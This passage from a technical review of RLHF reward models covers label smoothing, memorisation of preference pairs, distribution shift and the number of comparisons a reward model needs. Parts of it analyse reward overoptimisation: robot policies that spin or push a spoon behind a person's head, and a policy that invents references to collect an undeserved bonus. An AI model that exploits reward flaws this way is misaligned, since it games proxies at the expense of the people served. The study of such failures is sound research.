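Here r̂(a) is the maximum likelihood score of option a, n is the total number of comparisons, and λₐ is larger for options that judges have compared less often. In the simplest case, the penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons involving the option, so an option with one comparison gets a penalty about 32 times as large as an option with 1,000. The penalised score is deliberately biased. A policy that uses it will pass over some good responses that have little evidence behind them, but it is less likely to choose a bad response whose score is high by luck.

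Earlier theory shows that, with enough data, this method finds nearly the best option if judges compare the best option often enough and scores stay within fixed bounds. The three-option example breaks the second condition, and subtracting a finite penalty from an infinite score leaves it infinite. A neural network's scores may also be unbounded, and estimating the network's uncertainty is difficult and takes a lot of computation.

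Zhu, Jordan and Jiao therefore propose iterative data smoothing, which changes the labels during training. Let y be the label for a pair of responses A and B, starting at 1 if the judge chose A. In each epoch, the algorithm first trains the model on the current labels and then moves each label towards the model's own prediction:

y ← (1 − β)·y + β·σ(r(A) − r(B))

Suppose β is 0.7 and, after the first epoch, the model gives A a 60% chance of winning. The label falls from 1 to 0.72. In the next epoch, the loss on this pair is lowest when A's score is 0.94 points higher, so training no longer pushes the difference towards infinity. If the model still predicts 60% after that epoch, the label falls again, to 0.64.

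The method depends on scores and labels changing at different speeds. When judges have compared two options many times, the scores move quickly and reach roughly the right difference before the labels have changed much. When judges have compared them only once, the scores barely move while the labels drift towards 0.5, so the model gives the two options similar scores instead of giving one an extreme score.

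The speeds have to be right, and training still has to end in time. With unlimited data, the algorithm provably settles only where every option has the same score. If it ran for long enough, smoothing would erase even what the model had learned from common comparisons. A variant that weights each pair by the model's confidence can in theory settle on the true rewards, but in preliminary experiments it performed worse and overfitted.

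### How well smoothing worked

The first experiments used artificial problems like the three-option example, with 10 or 20 options and 60 comparisons. Test loss rose during training with maximum likelihood and pessimistic estimation, but kept falling with smoothing until the scores converged. Only smoothing led to the best policy when optimisation was strong. This evidence is limited because Zhu, Jordan and Jiao used a single random seed on a problem they had designed to make maximum likelihood fail. They suggest that pessimistic estimation failed because the scores had no bounds.

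The second set of experiments used language models and prompts from HH, a public data set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied new labels, and the researchers used them to train reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The labels were noisy because they were sampled at random, with probabilities set by the gold model's scores. With smoothing, test loss kept falling past the point where it began to rise under ordinary training.

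The researchers then took the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss from each method and used PPO to train a 125-million-parameter policy against it. With the ordinary reward model, the gold score began to fall within a few thousand steps, while with smoothing it kept rising. The comparison is fairly strong in one respect, because the ordinary model benefited from early stopping. On a second data set, of summaries, ordinary training caused a much smaller drop in test accuracy, but the two methods still produced policies with clearly different gold scores. Reward models with similar held-out loss can therefore behave very differently under optimisation.

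Several features of the design limit how far the results apply to real preferences. The policy was very small by current standards, and the penalty for moving away from the starting policy was very weak, at β = 0.001 (β here is the penalty's coefficient, not the smoothing rate). The gold model was itself trained on HH and may have shared biases with the smaller models, and no people judged the final responses. The smoothing runs also returned to the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch, so part of their stability came from another form of early stopping.

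Zhu, Jordan and Jiao attribute both overfitting and overoptimisation to chance variation in preference data, although they accept that bias may also contribute. Lambert, who wrote *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats overfitting and overoptimisation as separate problems in his lectures.

### When memorising rare examples helps

Smoothing and pessimism both discount rare comparisons, which can throw away useful information. Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that a model may have to memorise rare examples to predict as well as possible. Informally, he says a model has memorised an example's label if it predicts the label after training on that example but probably wouldn't have without it.

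The argument concerns long-tailed data, in which many kinds of example are individually rare but together make up a large share of the total. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 kinds of question that appear once each. Some will come up again, and the single training example is then the only evidence about the right answer. Others are mislabelled or will never recur, so memorising them gains nothing. The model cannot distinguish the two groups, so it has to memorise both to get close to the lowest achievable error. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, notes that useful rare examples and mislabelled ones both strongly affect the model's predictions on those same examples, so measuring this effect cannot separate them either.

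*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory by suggesting that memorised rare examples can also help with new inputs that combine their features. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), warns that memorisation can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical data sets.

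Noise is the main reason to be cautious about memorising preference labels. Suppose option 3 is equally likely, before any comparison, to be one point better or one point worse than option 1. If it then wins a single comparison, the best prediction is that the next judge will choose it with probability 0.61. Maximum likelihood gives 1, and complete smoothing gives 0.5. If judges picked the better option 95% of the time, the best prediction would be about 0.9, and memorising the label would be nearly right. How much a reward model should learn from a rare comparison depends on how reliable the judges are.

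### Measuring what reward models memorise

A gap between training and held-out accuracy shows that a model has memorised something, but not which pairs. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured memorisation separately for every pair. They trained many reward models on different subsets of the same data and calculated

counterfactual memorisation = average probability given to the judge's choice by models that trained on the pair − the same average for models that did not

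If models trained on a pair give the judge's choice a probability of 0.90, and models trained without it give 0.35, the pair has a memorisation score of 0.55. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.93, the score is only 0.02, because the models could predict the choice from other data.

The researchers used two data sets in which people rated replies to their own prompts. PRISM has about 1,400 users and 57,900 pairs. The English part of Community Alignment they used has about 770 users and 137,000 pairs. For each data set they trained 25 reward models, and each pair was used to train 20 of them and held out from the other five. They split the data by user, so no model could learn a person's tastes from some pairs and apply them to that person's held-out pairs.

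The reward models were deliberately trained for three epochs, although held-out performance was best after one. By the third epoch, held-out accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. Training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, a sign that the models had memorised individual pairs. The final models were therefore overfitted relative to their earlier checkpoints, and the results apply better to overfitted reward models than to ones stopped after one epoch.

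Verhoeven and colleagues wanted to find out what the memorised pairs had in common. They recorded 84 features of each response, such as length, politeness and whether it refused the request, and added information from the data sets about users and responding models. They then trained a small network to predict each pair's memorisation score from the differences between its two responses, and estimated how much each feature contributed. The network explained 39% of the variation in memorisation on PRISM and 33% on Community Alignment.

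### Easy pairs

The models memorised pairs on which people had a clear preference. PRISM users rated each response from 1 to 100, and the researchers measured the strength of a preference by the difference between the two ratings. Models trained on a pair did much better when this difference was large, while models that had not seen the pair did only slightly better, except when the difference was extreme.

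Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because a good reward model should get obvious cases right without having seen them and memorise only subtle ones. They suggest that the Bradley–Terry loss is responsible, since a model can safely lower it by widening the score difference on pairs it already ranks correctly. The loss does not fully explain the finding, because its gradient is largest on pairs the model gets wrong.

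Part of the pattern on PRISM may come from the training method. The loss for those models included an extra term based on the same ratings, and the paper cites earlier work in which such a term improved accuracy on clearly different responses but reduced it on similar ones. The Community Alignment models showed the same pattern without such a term. But users in that data set picked only their favourite of four responses, so the researchers had to estimate preference strength from prompts that several people had answered. Only about 2% of conversations began with a prompt the researchers supplied, so the estimate probably rests on a small part of the data.

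### Accidents of data collection

On PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which of 21 language models had written each response. The reward models' input did not include the language models' names, but the reward models could detect differences in style. They learned to give higher scores to responses from the language models that users generally preferred, and did badly on unseen pairs in which one of those language models lost. They predicted such pairs much better after training on them.

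On Community Alignment, where one language model wrote all the responses, the reward models performed poorly on new users with at most a secondary education. The researchers found no difference in these users' English or in the topics they discussed. Nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. The reward models may therefore have memorised something about how that group was recruited, though the study does not identify what.

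Reward models can depend on the particular people who labelled their training data. To estimate how much this affected InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the new labellers' preferences with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labellers in the training groups, so most of what they had learned carried over to other people.

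A reward model that favours responses from popular models is not necessarily overfitting. If PRISM users really do prefer some models, this tendency improves predictions on new PRISM data. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) makes a similar point about the Skywork preference data, where reward models learn surface cues that predict which response the judge chose. More data from the same source would strengthen both tendencies. They cause errors when the responses come from elsewhere, or when a policy learns to imitate a popular model's style without its quality.

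### Simple rules and their exceptions

Length influenced the reward models' predictions more for unseen pairs than for pairs in their training data. The models could usually predict a judge's preference for the longer or more complex response without having seen the pair, but they often had to memorise preferences for the shorter one. Many of the preferred responses in the most heavily memorised PRISM pairs were brief, and some were a single word.

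The same pattern appeared with compliance. The models readily predicted that a judge would prefer a response that did what the user asked, but had to memorise cases in which the judge preferred a refusal. The researchers describe this as overgeneralisation. Training on an exception taught the models the right answer for that pair, but they still applied the simple rule to new pairs.

Feldman argues that a model should memorise rare but informative examples, and a short answer that beats a long one may be such an example. The reward models in the study did memorise these examples, but further training still made their predictions on new data worse. Memorisation alone does not explain the decline, since a model can fit noisy labels and still predict well, which is known as benign overfitting. The decline does not refute Feldman's argument either, because a model can memorise useful exceptions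 and harmful noise at the same time.

The measurements have other limits. Five models per pair give a noisy estimate of how well a reward model predicts an unseen pair. Splitting by user could also confuse a pair's difficulty with a user's peculiarities, although memorisation scores varied much more within users than between them. The links between features and memorisation are correlations, and the researchers did not change the features to see whether memorisation changed.

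The main experiments also used a language model with only 1 billion parameters and used LoRA to train about 2% as many weights, which tends to reduce memorisation. A smaller set of runs with 3 billion parameters gave very similar results, with slightly more memorisation, but Verhoeven and colleagues draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion. A direct test of Feldman's argument would be to remove the most heavily memorised pairs, retrain the reward model, and check whether its predictions on new pairs improved or worsened.

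## How distribution shift differs from overfitting

A reward model's held-out error measures how often it is wrong on new comparisons from the same source as its training data. Developers then usually use the model to train a policy, whose responses gradually stop resembling that data. The reward model can make many more errors on those responses, even if it has not overfitted at all.

### Splitting the error in use

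Let P be the training distribution and Q the distribution of comparisons on which developers use the model. L̂(r) is still the training loss, and L_P(r) and L_Q(r) are the expected losses under P and Q. Then

L_Q(r) = L̂(r) + [L_P(r) − L̂(r)] + [L_Q(r) − L_P(r)]

The first bracket is the generalisation gap, where overfitting shows up. The second is the change in expected loss between P and Q, which is the effect of distribution shift. The equation holds for every model because L̂(r) and L_P(r) cancel.

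Suppose a reward model has a loss of 0.45 on its training pairs, 0.55 on held-out pairs and 0.90 on pairs of responses from an optimised policy. The gap between training and held-out loss, which reflects overfitting, is 0.10, and distribution shift adds another 0.35. A developer who compared only the training and held-out losses would see less than a quarter of the total increase.

A large shift, like a large gap, does not necessarily mean that the model is bad, because the second bracket also grows when comparisons from Q are harder to predict. If judges split 75 to 25 on pairs from P and 60 to 40 on pairs from Q, even a perfect predictor's expected loss rises from 0.56 to 0.67. Researchers can allow for this by comparing the model's loss on Q with that of a model trained on data from Q, because the same disagreement among judges affects both.

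### What can shift

The probability of a labelled comparison is the probability of the prompt, times the probability of the two responses given that prompt, times the probability of the judge's choice given the prompt and both responses. Any of these three probabilities can change between training and use.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested prompt shift and response shift separately in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. For prompt shift, they trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles that the same labellers had judged. For response shift, they kept the prompts from the UltraFeedback data set but had a newer language model write the responses. Statisticians call both covariate shift, because the inputs change while the rule connecting them to labels stays the same.

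When the judging standard changes, the same two responses to the same prompt get a different verdict, so a reward model that predicted the old judges perfectly will be wrong about the new ones. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary label noise. Independent deviations that average zero fade as labels accumulate, but a systematic shift in the labellers' state persists and enters the reward model. If the shift changes the difference between two responses' scores by Δr, it multiplies the optimal policy's odds between those responses by exp(Δr/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. For example, if tired labellers' preference for short answers adds 0.5 to the scores of short answers, then at β = 0.1 the policy's odds of writing a short answer instead of a long one rise about 148-fold.

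Standards also differ between users at any one time. In Zhou and Li's test of varied preferences, the best reward model ranked 70% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Some distribution shifts have external causes, such as a company launching its chatbot in a new country, students starting to ask about exams, or developers applying an old reward model to a newer language model's responses. Others come from optimisation itself. Zhao describes how a policy can produce styles, lengths or formats, or exploit loopholes, that were rare in the preference data, which forces the reward model to extrapolate.

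Under a KL penalty, optimisation multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), which *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes as an exponential tilting of the starting policy. Because this factor depends on the learned score r, the policy moves towards responses the reward model overrates and away from those it underrates. New users' prompts have no such tendency, and may well fall where the model is accurate. A reward model could therefore cope with a large shift in prompts but fail under a smaller one caused by optimisation.

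### How a rare error becomes a common one

Let p(z) and q(z) be the probabilities of an input z under P and Q. The ratio q/p limits how much damage a shift can do. Let e(z) be the model's error on z, for example 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

error under Q = Σ q(z)·e(z) = Σ [q(z)/p(z)]·p(z)·e(z) ≤ W × error under P

where W is the largest value of q/p. The inequality follows from replacing each ratio with the largest one, and it works for any error measure that is never negative.

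Suppose a reward model is wrong only about responses with invented references, which make up 1% of P. Its error under P is 1%, so its held-out accuracy is 99%. If the optimised policy puts 50% of its output in that region, W is 50 and the bound on the error is 50%. The actual error in use is also 50%, so no tighter bound in terms of W is possible.

A small undeserved bonus is enough to move the policy that far. For the odds of inventing references to rise from 1:99 to 1:1, exp(r/β) must reach 99, which happens when the score advantage r is 4.6β. At β = 0.1, that is a bonus of 0.46.

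If all other responses become rarer in proportion, the KL divergence of this policy from its starting point is only about 1.6 nats. Best-of-12 sampling has about the same KL divergence, but it can return an invented reference at most 12% of the time, because best-of-n sampling makes no response more than n times as likely. Two policies with the same KL divergence can therefore differ greatly in how often they expose the same flaw.

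The ratio is even larger for pairs of the policy's own responses. In P, both responses have invented references in only one pair in 10,000, but in the optimised policy's output they do in 25% of pairs, a ratio of 2,500. The training data contain almost no evidence about which of two such responses is better.

The bound describes the worst case, so the error may not rise at all if the policy moves mostly into regions where the reward model is accurate. If Q includes anything that P never produces, W is infinite and the bound places no limit on the error.

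Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, replace the largest ratio with an average. They bound the difference between a policy's measured performance and its true performance by the sum of a sampling error, a reward-shift error and an error from clipping extreme values of the KL penalty, which developers do to stabilise training. The reward-shift error is at most

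√(E_P[(q/p)²]) × √(E_P[(r̂ − r*)²])

where r̂ is the learned reward, r* is the true reward, both lie between 0 and 1, and E_P is an average over P. If the model in the example overrates invented references by 1, the first factor is 5.03 and the second is 0.1. Their product of 0.50 almost exactly matches the amount by which the model overrates the policy's average response.

The first factor is at most the product of two coefficients, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in policy. Tang and colleagues separate them because they have different causes and remedies. Developers can reduce the prompt coefficient by collecting more varied prompts, while the policy coefficient depends on how hard they optimise the policy.

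The sampling error in this bound comes from testing the policy on a limited number of prompts and responses, not from the number of preference pairs. The reward model's error from training on a limited number of preference pairs is part of r̂ − r*, inside the reward-shift term. This bound therefore multiplies the effects of overfitting and shift, while the three-part split of the loss adds them. If better training reduced the model's expected squared error from 0.01 to 0.0001, the bound on the reward-shift error would fall from 0.50 to 0.05, even though the policy had moved just as far.

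### When more data helps

It is tempting to conclude that more data cures overfitting but not distribution shift. To test this rule, let r_P be the best reward function the network could learn from unlimited data drawn from P, and r_Q the best it could learn from unlimited data drawn from Q. A trained model r̂ then falls short on Q by

L_Q(r̂) − L_Q(r_Q) = [L_Q(r̂) − L_Q(r_P)] + [L_Q(r_P) − L_Q(r_Q)]

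More data from P brings r̂ closer to r_P but leaves the second bracket unchanged. The rule is therefore true only when the second bracket is positive.

| Relation between P and Q | Model | Result of unlimited data from P |
|---|---|---|
| P covers Q | Can express the true reward | Correct preferences on Q |
| P covers Q | Cannot express it | The best compromise for P, which may be poor on Q |
| Q lies partly outside P | Has exactly the right mathematical form | Can still be correct on Q |
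| Q lies partly outside P | Flexible, or has the wrong form | No guarantee on Q |
| Judges apply a new standard | Any | A precise estimate of the old standard |

The rule fails in the first row. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that with unlimited data, Bradley–Terry training recovers the correct preference probability for essentially every comparison that can occur under P, provided some scoring function the network can express produces those probabilities. If Q contains only such comparisons, the model is also correct under Q. Shift still makes accuracy harder to achieve. With a largest ratio of 50, developers would need an error of 0.02% under P to guarantee an error of 1% under Q.

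Ge, Tang and colleagues worked out this cost for models with a fixed number of parameters. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023), they prove that the excess loss on Q is at most proportional, up to a logarithmic factor, to

Tr(I_Q · I_P⁻¹) / n

Here n is the number of training examples, and I_P and I_Q are the Fisher information under P and Q, a measure of how precisely examples from each distribution determine the parameters. Suppose the true score is a fixed number of points per word, and the model has to learn only that number. If paired responses differ by 50 words in P and 500 in Q, the expression is up to 100 times as large as without a shift, so reaching the same accuracy on Q takes up to 100 times as many comparisons. Ge and colleagues also prove that no other method could do better by more than a constant factor.

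Their theorem does not require P to cover Q. The model in the example learns the right number even if no training pair differs by 500 words, because a straight line fitted to short answers also gives the right score for long ones. But this depends on the true reward being a straight line. If judges like longer answers up to 200 words and dislike them beyond that, and every training answer is shorter than 200 words, the data don't show the turning point. The model will keep rewarding length beyond 200 words, however many comparisons it trains on.

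Researchers disagree about how much this matters for large reward models. Ge and colleagues argue that modern networks are expressive enough to come close to representing the true function. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama assume that the network generally cannot express the true human reward. They conclude that training against a fixed reward model may miss the best policy even with unlimited preference data and reinforcement learning.

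Both could be partly right. A more expressive network is more likely to be able to represent the true reward, which helps wherever P provides data. But it can also represent many false rewards that agree with the true one on P and differ elsewhere, so a good fit on P is weaker evidence that it will extrapolate correctly. Ge and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, which is not true for neural networks.

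A model that cannot represent the true reward can fail even when P covers Q well. Suppose judges prefer the longer answer 75% of the time for open-ended questions and the shorter one 75% of the time for factual questions. A reward model with a single weight for length, trained on a mixture that is 90% open-ended, will favour long answers everywhere because that matches 70% of all labels. If it is then used only on factual questions, its accuracy is 25%, whereas a negative weight on length would give 75%. The ratio q/p is only 10, and more data from the same mixture won't change this result, but retraining with extra weight on the factual questions would.

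Pukdee and colleagues used artificial data to measure the error that remained as the sample grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons. The average error in predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when a score could express the preferences, and from 10.2 to 6.6 points when it could not. The learned scores approached the same target in both cases, so most of the remaining difference came from the model's form.

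### High test accuracy and useless policies

The clearest demonstration of distribution shift without overfitting comes from simulated robots. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues used three tasks: moving a robot arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a known true reward. They recorded a trained robot's attempts with varying amounts of random action mixed in, and used the true reward to label the better attempt in each pair. They trained a reward model on 52,326 of these comparisons, then trained new policies on either the learned reward or the true one.

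| Task | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 95.4% | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 98.7% | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 95.4% | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Test accuracy was at most 2.6 points below training accuracy, and for Reacher it was higher, so overfitting on the original distribution cannot explain the failures. Poor reinforcement learning cannot explain them either, because the learned reward was higher for the failed policy than for the successful one in every task. For Reacher, the failed policy had a learned reward of 45.0 and a true reward of −42.7, while the successful policy had a learned reward of 3.4 and a true reward of −5.6.

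The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun very fast. In the training data, speed was slightly correlated with reward, and the reward model had given speed a small positive weight. At ordinary speeds, this weight hardly affected how two attempts ranked, but a policy could raise its score a lot by spinning faster than anything in the data.

In the feeding task, most recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a lower absolute distance. The signed distance becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth, but both measures rank frontal approaches in the same order. Once the policy began to optimise the score, it moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

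The itch-scratching result may have a different cause. Adding more data, enlarging the network and removing irrelevant inputs all failed to produce a working policy. Performance rose sharply after the addition of an input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched successfully. The original inputs already contained enough information to work this out, so the failure was probably due to the difficulty of learning a complicated combination of them, and not just to a lack of coverage in the training data.

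The reward models were trained on less varied data than the number of comparisons suggests. That number is exactly how many pairs 324 attempts can form, so the data probably contained only 324 distinct attempts. The test pairs came from 60 other attempts, so the test accuracies are good evidence of how the models perform on new attempts of the same kind. A larger sample from the same process would have helped only if it included enough examples of fast spinning or spoons behind heads to correct the scores.

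### Accuracy on shifted prompts, responses and data sets

Experiments on language produce less dramatic results, partly because most of them measure ranking accuracy without training a policy. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model for English summaries by translating the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German.

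| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translated responses lowered accuracy about three times as much as translated prompts and made the model more overconfident. When LeVine and colleagues replaced words at random, accuracy fell less than they expected, even with completely random prompts. The model seems to have scored summaries mostly without using the text they summarised, so its resistance to prompt shift may be a weakness. The study used one small, several-year-old model, and machine translation may have erased some of the differences that made one summary better than the other.

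Lin and colleagues found that reward models with similar held-out accuracy can differ in how well they handle distribution shift. They compared ordinary reward models with the implicit ones that direct preference optimisation (DPO) produces. The ordinary model was more accurate in 52% of experiments on held-out data, but in over 90% of experiments on other data sets.

Switching to a different data set usually changes the prompts, responses and judging standards together. Pukdee and colleagues trained each model on 10,000 pairs and tested it on UltraFeedback. A model trained on UltraFeedback reached 82.2% accuracy, while models trained on three other data sets reached between 74.0% and 78.4%. Sample size cannot explain the difference. The test labels came from another reward model, so the figures measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

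*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines weak-to-strong training, in which a large model learns from a smaller model's labels. Researchers use it to simulate a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. A large model trained this way on HelpSteer3, a data set of human preferences, scored 75.7% on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs but 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, a data set about helpful replies.

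Part of that drop could come from the smaller model's mistakes, so Le and colleagues also trained the same large model on the original labels. These are its accuracies on three data sets.

| Training data | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

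The model trained on HelpSteer3 loses 18.4 points when it moves to Anthropic Helpful, but even a model trained on Anthropic Helpful reaches only 72.6% there. About 6.7 points of the drop therefore occur because Anthropic Helpful is harder to predict, and the other 11.7 come from training on a different data set. Across all the data sets and models in the study, including ones about harmlessness, the loss from training on a different data set averaged 5.2 points. Learning from the smaller model's labels by the standard method added only 1.2 points of loss on average, so distribution shift had a larger effect than weak supervision.

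A larger sample did not make up for the difference between data sets. Anthropic Helpful has about 115,000 training pairs and HelpSteer3 about 18,000, yet the model trained on Anthropic Helpful did 11.6 points worse on HelpSteer3 than the model trained on HelpSteer3. The experiment doesn't show which kind of shift was responsible, because the data sets differ in several ways. HelpSteer3's preferred responses are about seven times as long and its prompts more than three times as long. Its labellers also graded how strongly they preferred a response, while Anthropic's only chose the better one.

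One of the study's side experiments suggests that overfitting and distribution shift compound each other. When the large model was trained on HelpSteer3 with weak labels, stopping at the lowest held-out loss raised accuracy by 0.8 points on HelpSteer3, 2.3 on Anthropic Helpful and 1.5 on UltraFeedback. Reducing overfitting helped more on the new data sets than on the original one, although the differences are small and come from a single setting.

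### An input type the sample missed

The definitions are harder to apply when P contains a type of input that happens not to appear in the sample. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 asks about drug interactions. A data set of 10,000 comparisons has a 37% chance of containing no such prompts. In that case, the reward model has to extrapolate from other medical questions, and it might give the judges' preferred answer a probability of only 0.01, for a loss of 4.6.

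When developers use the model on P, these questions add less than 0.0005 to the expected loss, too little for an ordinary held-out test to detect. If the model is then used in a pharmacy app where these questions make up 20% of prompts, they add 0.92. Under the split into gap and shift, almost all of this counts as shift. But the questions were already part of P, and a sufficiently expressive model would have learned to answer them from unlimited data from P, so by the other test the problem is a small sample.

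The split shows that the loss appeared because the inputs changed, and the unlimited-data test shows that P contains the evidence needed to remove it. The error isn't overfitting, because the model never fitted anything about drug interactions. If the model had fitted a misleading label on one drug-interaction question in the sample, the shift would have magnified overfitting instead.

The cheapest remedy for distribution shift is to collect comparisons on the kinds of prompts the app will receive. If developers sampled from the training distribution P, they would need about a million comparisons to get 100 about drug interactions. If they know the app will handle such questions, they can write 100 prompts about drug interactions and have people compare the responses.

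### A shortcut that holds only in the data set

The opposite problem arises when a cue predicts the label throughout the data set but nowhere else. Suppose every preferred response is correct and ends with a follow-up question, and every rejected response is incorrect and ends without one. The reward model gives a points for correctness and b points for the question. The two cues always occur together, so the training loss depends only on a + b. If the best total is 2, the loss is the same whether (a, b) is (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2).

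The choice among the three models matters once a policy writes a correct answer without a question and an incorrect answer with one. The models give the correct answer win probabilities of 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12. Gradient descent starting with both weights at zero would raise them equally and reach (1, 1). More data of the same kind would never distinguish the models. In Ge and colleagues' terms, I_P has no inverse, so their guarantee does not apply even though the model can express the true reward.

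*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces small grid worlds with similar shortcuts. In three of the tasks, an agent walks to a goal carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves. The recorded attempts often end with the agent stopping at the goal, so calm water predicts success. The environment is the same during testing, and the shift begins only when a policy learns that it can calm the water by stopping anywhere.

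In the version with lava, ordinary preference learning had an average return of 8.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8. It learned the real goal in some runs and the false one in others, depending on the random seed. A method that chose more informative comparisons from recorded attempts averaged 17.7, with a standard deviation of 2.0, which suggests that some of those attempts could distinguish the two goals. Five runs are weak evidence for the size of the improvement.

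Other tasks in the benchmark change the environment from outside between training and testing. The agent has to pick up a key, and most keys are yellow during training but can be any colour during testing. About 10% of the training environments break this pattern, so a reward model could in principle learn the right reward from unlimited data.

Whether such a shortcut counts as overfitting depends on what developers mean by P. If P is the process that produced this data set, the shortcut also holds in new draws from P, so held-out accuracy is high and the later failure is distribution shift. If P is a wider population of data sets from many companies and groups of labellers, this data set is a sample of one. The shortcut is then an accident of that sample, and learning it is overfitting. Under either definition, developers can address the problem by collecting data from more sources, but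 not by collecting more pairs from the same source.

The relationship between length and preference can change between data sets. Le and colleagues report that the preferred response is the longer one in 59% of pairs in Anthropic Helpful but only 34% in RAIL, a data set about harmlessness. A rule that favours longer responses would do somewhat better than guessing in a held-out test on the first data set and worse than guessing on the second. Developers have to hold out an entire data set to find out which cues a reward model has learned, because a random split of one data set leaves the same shortcuts in both the training and test sets.

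## How many comparisons a reward model needs

About 4,600 held-out comparisons are enough to measure a reward model's accuracy to within two percentage points. No similar figure exists for training one, because the number depends on how much the underlying language model has already learned and how much new information each comparison adds. Bounds from learning theory are far larger than the number developers need in practice, so experiments provide more useful evidence.

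### Measuring one model

Suppose a reward model ranks a share a of all pairs from the training distribution correctly, and a share â of n held-out pairs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent values between 0 and 1, limits how often the two shares differ by ε or more:

P(|â − a| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

The proof starts from the fact that, for any positive t, the chance that the number of correct rankings exceeds its expected value by at least nε is at most the average of exp(t × excess), divided by exp(tnε). Each pair multiplies that average by at most exp(t²/8), because it scores either 0 or 1. The chance is therefore at most exp(nt²/8 − tnε), which is smallest at t = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same argument applies to scores that are too low, which gives the factor of 2.

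Let δ be the chance of a larger error that developers are willing to accept. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of two percentage points at 95% confidence, ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.05, so n is 3.69/0.0008, or about 4,600. Halving the error to one point takes four times as many pairs. The formula does not include the size of the network, so a large reward model needs no more test pairs than a small one. The formula is also conservative, since the usual normal approximation gives about 2,000 pairs for a model that is right about 70% of the time.

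### Reusing the held-out pairs

The figure of 4,600 applies to a model that developers chose without looking at the held-out pairs. Usually they train many models, score them all on the same pairs and keep the best. The chance that at least one of k scores is off by ε or more is at most the sum of the k separate chances, so

n = ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²)

With 1,000 candidates, n is 10.6/0.0008, or about 13,200. Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates adds only about 2,900 pairs.

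With too few pairs, the winning model's score is partly luck. Suppose 1,000 models all have a true accuracy of 70% and make independent errors on 1,000 held-out pairs. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the best of the 1,000 will be around 74.7%. The developers have overfitted the validation set, even though they never trained on it. If one of the models had a true accuracy of 72%, it would usually score below a luckier one. Real candidates make many of the same errors, which reduces the effect. Developers can also test the winner on 4,600 fresh pairs, where the first formula applies again.

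Reuse requires more pairs when each result influences what developers try next. Suppose they run 20 rounds and learn only whether each new model beat the previous best. Their choices could have led to about a million different models, and covering them all takes about 22,000 pairs. A hundred rounds would take about 91,000. These are worst-case figures, and developers who follow good ideas rather than reacting to chance differences will overfit much less.

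The whole field reuses public benchmarks in this way. In a comparison of 31 open reward models, *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that models scoring over 90 on RewardBench did not consistently do better on newer benchmarks than models scoring about 80. Developers may have overfitted to RewardBench by repeatedly selecting models on it, but the newer benchmarks also test different things. Sixteen of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model or very similar training data, so the field was trying fewer distinct ideas than the number of models suggests.

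### Bounds on learning

Training also uses a sample to choose a model, but the candidates are all the possible settings of the network's weights. A network with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 128 billion settings. With that many candidates, the formula for k candidates requires about 110 trillion comparisons to guarantee that training accuracy is within two points of expected accuracy. A useful bound requires more assumptions about the problem.

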